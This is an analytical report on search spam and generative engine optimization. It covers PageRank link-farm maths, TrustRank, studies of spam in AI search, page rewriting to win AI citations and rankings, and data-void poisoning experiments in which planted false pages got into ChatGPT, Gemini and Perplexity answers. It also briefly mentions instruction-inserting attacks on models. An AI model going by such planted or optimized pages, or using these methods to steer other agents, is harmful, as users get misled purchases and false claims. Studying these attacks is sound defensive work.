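The classic relevance score, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity across a collection of documents. In the taxonomy's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, or 0.2, and occurs in 4 of the 40 documents, which gives a rarity of 10. The page scores 2 for that word. Its author can't change how rare the word is, but can repeat it. If 15 of the 30 words were "apple", the score would rise to 5, but readers would learn less from the page.

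Repeating a few words helps a page rank for a few queries. To get a little traffic from many queries instead, a spammer puts thousands of unrelated words on one page. This works best for obscure words, because few legitimate pages contain them. Both tricks are easy to spot, so some spammers scatter their words through copied news articles or stitch together sentences from several sources. Spammers can also put words in titles and in the clickable text of links, which search engines give extra weight. Search engines once used the list of keywords in each page's header too, but they began to discount or ignore it after spammers filled it with junk.

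The simplest form of link spam is to build many sites that all link to one target. Spammers also get links from people who don't know they are helping. They post in comment sections, get listed in web directories with careless editors, or set up a "honey pot", a useful resource such as a copy of a software manual that contains hidden links to the spam. They also buy domains whose registration has lapsed, because old links from other sites still point there.

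Hiding techniques keep readers and the search engine's staff from noticing the techniques that raise a page's score. Besides using white text on a white background, spammers put links on transparent images one pixel wide, or send visitors straight on to another page. In cloaking, a site's server recognizes the crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, and sends it a different page from the one people get. Cloaking can also work on AI companies' crawlers. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that some differences are harmless, as when a site sends crawlers a copy without menus and advertisements.

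One estimate, based on three samples from 2002 and 2003 that researchers checked by hand, was that 10–15% of the web's content was spam. In the samples, 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites were spam. The estimate is rough because each sample had fewer than 800 usable items, and pages and sites are different units.

### PageRank and the link farm

The best-known importance score is PageRank, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described with two colleagues in 1998. A page is important if important pages link to it:

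*r*(*p*) = *c* × Σ *r*(*q*)/*L*(*q*) + (1 − *c*)/*N*.

Here *r*(*p*) is the score of page *p*, and the sum runs over every page *q* that links to it. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, so a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and the damping factor *c* is usually 0.85. The score is the share of time a person would spend on the page if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average is 1/*N*.

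The weak point is the last term. Every page receives (1 − *c*)/*N* merely for existing, and a link farm collects these small amounts in one place. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for a farm with one target and *m* supporting pages. The supporting pages link only to the target, which links only to them. If *t* is the target's score and *b* the score of each supporting page, then

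*t* = *cmb* + (1 − *c*)/*N*

*b* = *ct*/*m* + (1 − *c*)/*N*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − *c*²)*t* = (1 − *c*)(1 + *cm*)/*N*, and therefore

*t* = (1 + *cm*)/((1 + *c*)*N*).

With *c* = 0.85 and *m* = 1,000, the target's score is 851/1.85 = 460 times the average, with no links from outside the farm. No other arrangement of links among the same pages gives the target a higher score.

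The farm's 1,001 pages have a total importance of 1,001/*N*, exactly as much as 1,001 average pages, but the target holds 46% of it. Each further page adds about 0.46/*N* to the target, so doubling its score takes roughly twice the pages. The cost of domains and hosting once made large farms impractical, but by 2005, according to the taxonomy, they were very common because both had become cheap.

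Links from outside sites help the target much more than links from farm pages. If a page on someone else's site has a score of 100/*N* and contains ten links, one of which points to the target, that link helps as much as 67 additional farm pages would. This is why spammers work so hard to get links onto sites they don't own.

Spammers can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them each have a farm with 1,000 supporting pages. If the two targets link to each other and drop their links back to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 460/*N* to 851/*N* without either spammer building another page. The gain comes from the scores of the supporting pages, which the spammers don't need people to visit.

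These figures describe the published formula. Search engines combine it with other signals and with spam filters, so a real farm of 1,000 pages may achieve nothing.

### Spreading trust from vetted sites

One remedy is to change who receives the baseline score that PageRank gives every page. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposes giving it only to a small set of "seed" sites that a person has examined. Trust then passes along links by the same rule as PageRank, shrinking at each step, and a site with many links passes less through each one. The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

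With this change, a link farm's target scores zero if no trusted page links to the farm, whether the farm has 1,000 supporting pages or a million. If outside links bring in trust *λ*, the target scores *cλ*/(1 − *c*²), or about 3.1*λ*. An ordinary page with the same incoming links would score 0.85*λ* if its own links returned no trust to it. The farm still helps because trust that leaves the target comes back to it, but the score no longer depends on *m*, so adding pages doesn't raise it.

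The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from an August 2003 crawl by the search engine AltaVista. After a first screening, they examined 1,250 sites by hand and kept 178 as seeds, all with a clearly identifiable organization behind them. They compared TrustRank with PageRank on a sample of 748 sites, 135 of them spam. They divided the crawled sites into 20 groups by PageRank score and made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam.

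TrustRank's results were weaker further down its ranking. Accepting only the top ten groups would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample. Spam would still have made up 14% of the accepted sites, compared with 18% of the whole sample. One of the researchers classified all the sampled sites himself, having learned how by watching a search company's experts. TrustRank also gave a score of zero to all of the more than 13 million sites with no incoming links, so it couldn't separate the honest ones from spam.

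More importantly for browsing agents, trust in a site is not evidence that a particular page on it is accurate. Many reputable sites link to Shopify, so TrustRank would presumably score its blog highly, including a ranking there that puts Shopify first. AI search products that favor highly ranked domains have the same weakness. Parasite SEO exploits this weakness by placing an outsider's page on a site that has already earned trust.

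### What a high rank says about quality

Spam filters remove the worst pages, but the remaining ones can still differ in how hard their owners have worked on ranking. A simple model shows what this does to a search engine's score. Let the score be

*s* = *q* + *g*,

where *q* is the page's quality and *g* is gaming, meaning whatever optimization adds to the score without helping the reader. Suppose that quality and gaming are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. A page of average quality then has *q* = 0, and a page with an average amount of gaming has *g* = 0.

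The best estimate of quality, given only the score, is the covariance of *q* and *s* divided by the variance of *s*, times the score. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. Because quality and gaming are independent, the covariance is just the variance of quality, so

E[*q* | *s*] = Var(*q*)/(Var(*q*) + Var(*g*)) × *s*.

If quality and gaming have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and a page with a score of 5 has an expected quality of 2.5. If gaming has four times the variance of quality, the fraction is one fifth, so the same page has an expected quality of 1 and gaming accounts for the other 4 points. The table gives quality in units of its standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance.

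| Variance of gaming | Expected quality per point of score | Chance that the higher-scoring of two pages is better | Expected quality of the top page among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 100% | 3.2 |
| Same as quality | 0.5 | 75% | 2.3 |
| Four times quality | 0.2 | 65% | 1.4 |

Even in the last row, the top page is much better than an average one, so ranking remains useful. But ranking also selects for gaming, which adds an average of 5.8 points to the top page's score. An agent that reads only the first few results gets pages that are somewhat better than average and far more optimized.

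Gaming makes the ranking worse only when some publishers do more of it than others. If every publisher optimized by the same amount, all the scores would rise together and the order would stay the same. This is the bottom right corner of the game between two sites, where both waste money but the ranking is no worse.

The assumption that quality and gaming are independent can fail in either direction. Good companies may also have good marketing departments. If the variance of gaming is four times that of quality and the correlation between them is 0.6, the fraction rises from 0.20 to about 0.30. If worse products need more promotion and the correlation is −0.6, the fraction becomes slightly negative, so a higher score predicts a worse page. A few publishers may also game far more than the bell curve allows, in which case the very highest scores are almost no guide to quality.

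People don't seem to correct for this. Communications of the ACM (2023) describes experiments at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences in which people searching for medical information clicked on results at or near the top, regardless of the pages' medical worth. Sebastian Schultheiß, who led the work, pointed out that one-sided content makes a page less useful to a reader but doesn't affect its ranking.

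### A year of searches for product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested the common complaint that optimized junk was taking over search results. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages and ranks them by their text alone.

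Pages with affiliate links were far more common in search results than on the web overall. They made up 29% of Startpage's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's and 2.35% of the fixed collection. (The paper's abstract says that "the majority of all search results" use affiliate marketing, which is more than these figures support.) Part of the gap is expected because the queries asked for reviews, and most reviewers want to earn something. ChatNoir also found fewer reviews of any kind, so its lower share doesn't make it the better search engine.

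Within the results, pages nearer the top had, on average, more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was almost perfect. These are averages over all the pages at each rank, though, and the features were weak predictors of where any one page would rank. In terms of the model above, the study measured signs of gaming and of writing quality, but not whether the recommended headphones were any good.

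The researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand. Spam sites made up 9% of them on Startpage, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. The two people classifying the sites disagreed mainly about "review farms", which publish superficial buying guides in bulk. Some of these looked much like magazines and others much like spam, and the researchers gave sites the benefit of the doubt.

"Is Google Getting Worse?" found that Google's results improved somewhat over the year. Spam sites often vanished after Google updated its ranking, and two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect. Affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had done this deliberately. The vocabulary of the results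 became steadily more repetitive on all the engines. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the advantage was shifting back and forth between search engines and optimizers.

### What researchers have measured since

The study ended before AI search was widespread, so its findings are best read as historical. A companion paper by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on YouTube, where at least a third of the product reviews that search engines returned were spam or low-quality productions. Google's updates looked less effective in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025). Three general updates and two spam updates during that study had little effect on the average quality of the sites in the results, although quality may have changed for particular queries.

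*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Some of these pages are good, so the figure doesn't measure spam.

AI search regularly cites AI-generated pages, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified about 16% of the sources cited by four products as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a much higher share for ChatGPT, rising from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June. The two studies used different questions, and the second found large differences between types of prompt. AI-text detectors also make mistakes, so neither study gives a reliable general rate.

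Rankings have become harder to measure. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to suspected rank trackers, the programs that record where pages appear. On 8.0% of its pages, one tracker found social media and forum sites in place of the sites it was following. The SEO company Ahrefs put the share at 5–20%, depending on the provider. Researchers who use such data without checking it could mistake the altered results for a real rise in Reddit's rankings.

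### AI search against 1,000 spam pages

Chen and colleagues at Fudan University built a test collection, SEO-Bench, to find out whether spam from traditional web search carries over to AI search. They searched Google for 2,499 terms connected with illegal goods and services and 9,301 trending terms from November 2024 to April 2025, saved the top 50 results for each, and used automatic classifiers to pick out spam. The final collection has 200 pages for each of five techniques: link farms, keyword stuffing, cloaking, redirection and "semantic confusion", which mixes illicit promotion with copied legitimate text.

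The researchers gave each page's search term to nine AI search systems three times, a total of 27,000 requests. ChatGPT ran on gpt-4o-mini, Gemini on gemini-1.5 and Perplexity on its sonar model. The others were Komo and five open-source systems that used gpt-4o-mini to write their answers. A spam page succeeded if the system listed it among the references for its answer. The researchers reported that the systems blocked 99.78% of the attempts. The table shows where the systems blocked them.

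| Stage | Average share of arriving spam pages blocked | Pages left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieving results | 98.2% | 15 |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 2 |

The 99.78% comes from chaining these averages, so it isn't a direct count of blocked pages. Results also differed between systems. Chaining Komo's own rates the same way suggests that it let through about 16 pages in 1,000, seven times the average. Perplexity let through about 6 in 1,000. ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages, partly because it usually didn't search. No system cited a keyword-stuffed page. Semantic confusion was the most successful technique, with about 4 pages in 1,000 getting through on average.

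The retrieval stage excluded most of the spam pages, but not all of this was due to filtering. The researchers chose pages that ranked somewhere in Google's top 50 for one exact term. An AI system that rewrites the term, uses a different index and keeps perhaps ten results would miss most of those pages even if they were honest. Isolating the effect of filtering would require knowing how often the systems retrieve honest pages at similar ranks. Perplexica, an open-source system, retrieved none of the spam, but this may not mean that it filters well. In a separate check, more than 60% of its links were unreliable because it invented web addresses.

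Filtering at the writing stage is less reassuring for ordinary commercial pages. When the researchers tracked illegal content through the systems, it made up 4.89% of retrieved links, 0.92% of cited links and 0.43% of what appeared in the answers. They attribute the decline to the models' safety training and their preference for sources that match the question. Neither would exclude an article that praises a mediocre office chair, because the article is legal and on topic.

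The classifiers also made mistakes. A hand check of 100 flagged pages per classifier found that 99 of the redirection pages used that technique, but only 77 of the semantic confusion pages did. If the error rates are similar in the test collection, some of the pages counted as spam that got through may not have been spam. The models are also several generations old, and newer systems rely on the web far more, which gives spam more chances to reach them.

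### 450 sites written for AI search

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues made their own pages. They set up 450 small sites in nine groups of 50, each site promoting a different invented brand of the same type of product. One group had plain text, and another used semantic confusion. The other seven each tried a technique designed for AI search:

- covering the search queries that a system is likely to generate
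- adding links between the sites
- adding images
- adding a further level of headings
- shortening the paragraphs
- removing material that isn't about the product
- arranging the text as questions and answers

The researchers then asked each system ten times to recommend products.

Shorter paragraphs did best on most systems. At the retrieval stage, they accounted for 28% of successful placements on Perplexity and 65% on GPT Researcher, compared with the 11% expected if placements were divided equally among the nine groups. Anticipating the queries was the next most effective technique. At the retrieval stage, it beat plain text on six of the seven systems that returned results, by a factor of more than two on most of them, but did worse on Perplexica. Semantic confusion, the most successful old technique in the first experiment, achieved almost no successful placements.

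These percentages are shares of the successful placements, not success rates. A technique with 40% of the placements may have succeeded nearly every time or hardly ever. Some of the totals also seem to be very small. Perplexity's shares at the writing stage are all multiples of 12.5%, which is what eight placements would produce. In that case, the 37.5% for shorter paragraphs represents three placements, and one more or fewer would change that share substantially. On Open WebUI, no test site reached the final answer.

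The researchers also told the systems to search only within the domain that held the test sites. This kept the experiment from misleading real users, but the pages competed only with one another, so the results can't show whether a page with short paragraphs would beat an established competitor on the open web. ChatGPT and Gemini, the two best-known assistants in the experiment, refused to open any of the sites, so this part has no results for them.

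The experiment suggests that the techniques that help a page rank have changed. Search engines can look for link farms and hidden text. They can't easily penalize short paragraphs and focused text, because good editors recommend these too, and a filter against them would hurt honest publishers first.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a commercial operation on the open web with more recent systems. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO firm, then used the accounts that published them to find other accounts that appeared to belong to the same network. They attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms for user-generated content. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services such as cosmetics, health products and courses. In earlier studies of Chinese search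 spam, at most a fifth of the content promoted such things, and most promoted gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. Much of the spam in SEO-Bench came from that older, illicit trade.

In October 2026, the researchers put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that named the client, even genuine news coverage. The questions were about product categories the network promoted, so its share of citations across all topics must be much smaller. Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of their answers, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories. Some of those clients might have been named even without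 the network's articles, but the study could not check this because it had no way to remove the articles and ask again.

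## How optimized pages change an agent's answers

To find out whether web pages changed an agent's answer, researchers have to compare it with an answer produced without those pages. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a rough comparison of this kind for health questions and estimated how often an agent comes across a content farm.

### What agents find when they search

For the estimate, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional user profiles. They ran the queries through Google and collected up to ten results for each, 8,933 in all. GPT-4.1 then flagged 380 of the results, or 4.3%, as probable content farms, mainly for shallow content, a lack of credible sources or heavy advertising.

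A small share of results can affect a much larger share of searches. If the 380 results were spread randomly across the searches, about a third of the searches would have returned at least one. The results probably cluster on certain topics, which would lower that figure. But an agent that runs several searches for one request has several chances to encounter one.

The researchers call their use of GPT-4.1 as a judge tentative. An article on a content farm can be accurate. The count would also miss a well-made page on which a company ranks its own product first, because such a page needn't look shallow or carry ads.

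GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 yes-or-no health questions. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, answered each question twice, once from memory and once with Google results. Its answer changed on 46 questions. The researchers read these cases and found that in most of them the model had become more willing to accept a risky treatment, often after reading sources such as anecdotal blogs.

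A changed answer is not always an error, because the experiment compared the two answers with each other, not with a correct one, and a search can correct a model's mistake. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. If Qwen3-8B gave a different answer to 2% of questions when asked twice without searching, that alone would produce about 20 of the 46 changes. But a yes-or-no test also misses subtler changes, such as a weaker warning or a different dose. Dong and colleagues' main benchmark avoids some of these problems by planting a page known to be unreliable among real results.

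The pages an agent finds also depend on which search system it uses. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on December 7 and 8, 2025. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between the two AI systems. If every list had ten pages, 0.18 would mean about three shared pages and 0.11 about two. For shopping keywords from Amazon, no pair scored above 0.08.

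Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use popular sites or sites run by governments and educational institutions. This seems to conflict with the Fudan team's finding that most AI search products favored highly ranked domains more than Google did. The two studies used different products and queries, so the preference probably varies between systems.

Publishers' choices may explain part of the difference. Sites that block Google's AI crawler appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though Google could still read their content. Grossman and colleagues note that reputable publishers often restrict such crawlers. A company that wants AI systems to recommend its products has no reason to restrict them, so its pages may appear in place of some of the publishers' pages.

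The AI system's sources may be as good as those in Google's ordinary results, but they are different, so someone who checks the ordinary results has not checked what the AI system used. Repeating the query in the AI system may not help either, because AI Overviews changed their sources between two runs of the same query more than ordinary search did.

### What makes a model use a passage

The text a model reads before it answers is called its context. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on how models answer when passages in their context disagree. They collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, asked it the question, and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. They paired each passage with at least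 five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. If the model's answer agreed with a passage in 9 of 12 trials, that passage's win rate would be 75%.

The models tested were Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all long out of date. Their answers depended mostly on how closely a passage matched the question. Adding "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, to the top of a passage raised its win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. When the models were asked to rate how convincing each passage was, their ratings had little to do with which passages won.

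GPT-4 was a partial exception, as its choices were much less closely tied to how well a passage matched the question. The experiment removed the web address and date from every passage, so it could not show whether a model would trust a hospital's website over a blog.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied real pages and a newer system, ChatGPT. They gave it difficult research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and recorded which pages it retrieved and which of those it cited. They then estimated how 15 page features relate to each outcome. The table gives odds ratios for some of these features. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a 10% chance to about 18%, and a ratio below 1 means that pages with the feature were less likely to be retrieved or cited.

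| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary at the start | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.91 (could be chance) | 0.75 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | 0.73 (could be chance) |

Format seems to affect which retrieved pages the model cites. Pages that opened with a summary were no more likely to be retrieved, but they were cited more often, perhaps because the model reads only the beginning of some pages. References helped but an authoritative tone did not, in contrast to the 2024 result.

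These are correlations, and BrowseComp's questions are about obscure facts, so pages full of figures and technical terms may do well because they contain the answer. The correlations also don't show that making a page's prose less fluent would help it.

### Why tests of GEO disagree

The best-known figure in the field comes from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, who reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. They took the top five Google results for each question, picked one at random and had a language model rewrite it. They tried nine ways of doing so, such as adding statistics, adding quotations or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an answer from the five pages. The simplest of their measures was the page's share of the answer:

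visibility = words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer.

If several pages support a sentence, they divide its words equally. A second version of the measure gives less weight to sentences further down.

The 40% is a relative gain. With five pages, the average share is 20%, so a 40% increase would take a page with an average share to 28%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the figure as a general claim because it is the maximum on one measure in one set-up.

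In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested most of the same methods and two of their own on product recommendations and ordinary questions, with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the page was rewritten. They found a statistically significant improvement in only three combinations of method and subject with GPT-4o mini, and in none with Haiku.

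Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the measures. Suppose a 100-word answer cites a page third and spends 20 words on it. After the page's owner adds more facts, the new answer still cites it third but spends 28 words on it. Aggarwal and colleagues' measure would show a 40% rise in visibility, while Puerto and colleagues' measure would show no change. A publisher who wants readers to absorb its facts would prefer the first measure, while a seller who wants to be the top recommendation would prefer the second. The models and tasks also differed, so the measures may not explain all of the disagreement.

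C-SEO Bench found that the order in which the model received the pages affected its answers much more than rewriting the pages did. When the researchers moved a retail product's description to the front of GPT-4o mini's context, the answer named the product 2.77 places earlier on average. The best rewriting method, which put a summary at the top of the description, moved it up by 0.36 places. For web questions, the gains were 0.87 places from reordering and 0.10 from rewriting. Many systems order the context by search ranking, so ordinary SEO may still help a page more than rewriting it for the model.

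Rewriting a page helped less as more competitors did it, as in the game between two sites. The gain approached zero when every page used the same method. This is unavoidable when the gain is measured by rank, because one page can move up only if another moves down.

### Winning the model and losing the search

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a method that replaces hand-written advice with rules learned from the AI systems. AutoGEO finds pairs of pages with very different shares of an answer, asks a language model to explain the difference, and merges thousands of explanations into a short list of rules. One rule is to cover all the main aspects of a topic. Another, for shopping questions, is to give clear recommendations or step-by-step instructions. A language model then rewrites pages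 to follow the rules.

AutoGEO's gains were far larger than those from earlier methods. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, its rewriting raised pages' share of the answer from 20% to 43% on research questions and from 18% to 34% on shopping questions. Two deliberate attacks that insert instructions to the model raised the share only to about 30% on the research questions. AutoGEO's rewriting left the quality of Gemini's answers about the same or slightly better, while the attacks mostly lowered it.

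But AutoGEO's tests gave the model five pages chosen in advance, one of them rewritten. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most GEO research fixes the pages in this way. Fixing them isolates the effect of the rewriting on the model, but it also means that a rewritten page can't drop out of the search results during the test.

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system with about 171,000 web pages to test the effects of rewriting a page. A word-matching formula called BM25 picks candidates, a model re-ranks them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each of 2,700 queries, the researchers rewrote a page already in the top ten and ran the search again. The last column below divides the second by the first.

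| Version of the page | Still in the top ten | Cited in the answer | Cited, among pages still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Main text rewritten, average of ten methods | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Main text rewritten by AutoGEO | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Only titles, headings and other metadata rewritten, average of ten methods | 83% | 52% | 63% |

AutoGEO seems to work as intended once the model has the page, since the citation rate in the last column rises from 50% to 67%. The publisher is still worse off overall, because 42% of the rewritten pages never reach the model. The pages that stayed in the top ten may also have been better to begin with, which would inflate the 67%. AutoGEO made pages much longer, which diluted the words that users search for. Other methods replaced those words, as when one rewritten page said "alimentary routines" instead of "eating".

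The test's design makes rewriting look worse than it would be for some publishers. Every page started in the top ten, so the figures in the first column could only fall, and the test has no page that climbed from 15th place into the model's context. The losses also depend on the search method. AutoGEO cut the share of pages among the top 20 candidates by 36% with BM25, which matches words, and by 2% with a method that compares meanings.

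*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested GEO with real web pages and much newer models. The researchers invented 80 brands and gave each six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. They left one product's description and reviews unchanged and rewrote the text for the others using five GEO methods. They then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok the addresses of all six pages and asked for a ranking.

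A method called CORE adds text to a product description, asks a model to rank the products and revises the text until the product's ranking improves. In the last rounds, it used rankings from ChatGPT. Commercial generative engine optimization (GEO) firms work in much the same way. The descriptions CORE revised ranked first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. The original descriptions ranked first for between 0% and 10%, below the roughly 17% expected for each version by chance.

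This result is compatible with the weak effects in C-SEO Bench, which used products that really differed and rewrote the text only once. CORE's six products were practically identical, so the model had little except the wording to choose by, and CORE could use repeated feedback. Wording probably matters most when a buyer would have trouble telling the products apart.

CORE did not succeed with every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of web addresses, most often put the original product first and ranked CORE's last on average. Page order also affected ChatGPT's rankings. CORE came first for 94% of brands when its page was first in the list ChatGPT received, and for 74% when its page was last. The experiment did not test whether the AI systems would have found the pages on their own.

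### When agreement is not confirmation

A careful agent, like a careful person, may look for a second source. This works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose that *n* pages each estimate the same quantity, such as how long a battery lasts, and that each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance *σ*², and the errors of any two pages have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of all the estimates is then

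(1/*n*²) × [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

With *m* fully independent pages, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent pages that the *n* pages are really worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten pages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Number of pages | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
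|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding pages soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent pages, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between pages. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand pages provide less evidence than two independent ones.

An agent that ignores the correlation between pages can become far too confident. Suppose each independent page would double the odds that a claim is true. Ten independent pages would multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten correlated pages that provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones should multiply them by roughly 3.5.

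The correlation in the formula is between the pages' errors, not their texts. If ten authors read the same price tag and give the same correct price, their agreement is harmless. Agreement is a problem when it comes from copying, as in the ranking competitions, where losing authors copied the winner and would have copied its mistakes too. Pages can also share errors without copying each other, for example when ten affiliate sites rely on the manufacturer's press release or ten content farms use the same language model to write their articles.

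Even the formula understates the error in one common case, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. If every battery seller overstates how long its batteries last, the average of their claims will be too high, no matter how many claims an agent reads or how independently the sellers wrote them.

An agent can't observe *r* directly. It can look for clues, namely near-identical sentences, the same unusual figure or links to one original source, but an AI tool can easily remove the first clue by rewording the text. Someone who pays for ten articles gains more from an agent that counts pages than from one that traces the claim to its origin.

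### One page on an empty topic

On some topics, an agent finds only one source and has nothing to compare it with. Guerra and colleagues tested this situation in their main experiment, published in October 2026. They invented 56 claims on topics with little or no online coverage, known as data voids, and published a single page about each claim. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Other pages gave meanings to made-up terms such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a skeptical question about each claim, for a total of 504 answers.

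The planted content appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The system cited the page in nearly all of these, and in a few it repeated the content without a citation or merely listed the link. It gave a warning or expressed doubt in only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the content. In the other 109, or 22% of all answers, it cited or repeated an invented claim without any caution.

Whether a page got into an answer depended most on the site that hosted it. Pages on a domain more than six years old got into 56% of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google got into 29%, and pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never appeared. Gemini used pages on the old domain 78% of the time and pages on the submitted new sites 14% of the time, while ChatGPT used both about equally.

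The wording of the page seemed to matter much less. The team included technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and safety advice in 46 pages and left them out of the other ten. It found no clear difference in success between the two groups. It could rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. A page without competitors may not need such features.

Users could do little to protect themselves. Skeptical questions did not clearly reduce how often the content appeared, but 41% of the answers that used or cited it included a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions. However, a person who has just heard of something new has no particular reason to ask skeptically.

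These pages were deliberately false, so the experiment was a case of poisoning. An honest company can create the same situation without trying, because a new brand name is a data void until other people write about it. When a company launches a desk called the Velmora, for example, the only pages that use the name at first belong to the company or to people it has paid. An agent that looks up whether Velmora desks are sturdy will find the company's claim that they are. If the claim is true, it helps the user, and the agent might have found no answer without the company's page.

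The results don't apply directly to broad questions, because every question in the study contained the key terms from the planted page. When a user asks for the best standing desk without naming Velmora, the company's page has to compete with hundreds of others. But if the agent sees Velmora in one listicle and searches for the name to check the claim, the second search leads into the data void. The agent then has two sources that agree, both of which probably originated with the company.

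The differences between domains also strengthen the incentive to publish on large sites run by others. Agents may not see an accurate page on a small manufacturer's new site, while they do see a sponsored article about the manufacturer's rival on an old, well-known site.

Niche products may stay in a data void for years. So few people look them up that advertising can't pay for an independent review, but the manufacturer can pay for its own page with a few extra sales.

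## How sellers' wording changes what shopping agents buy

A person who asks an AI system for the best desk lamp can look at the lamp before paying for it. When an agent places the order itself, it pays before anyone has read the product page. The user may not discover that the lamp was a poor choice until it arrives, and may never learn that the same page offered a better one. Similarly, a coding agent may install recommended software before its user has heard of it.

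Sellers also get better feedback than companies that can only count citations. A shop can change a product's title and see whether orders change, without knowing anything about the model that reads the title.

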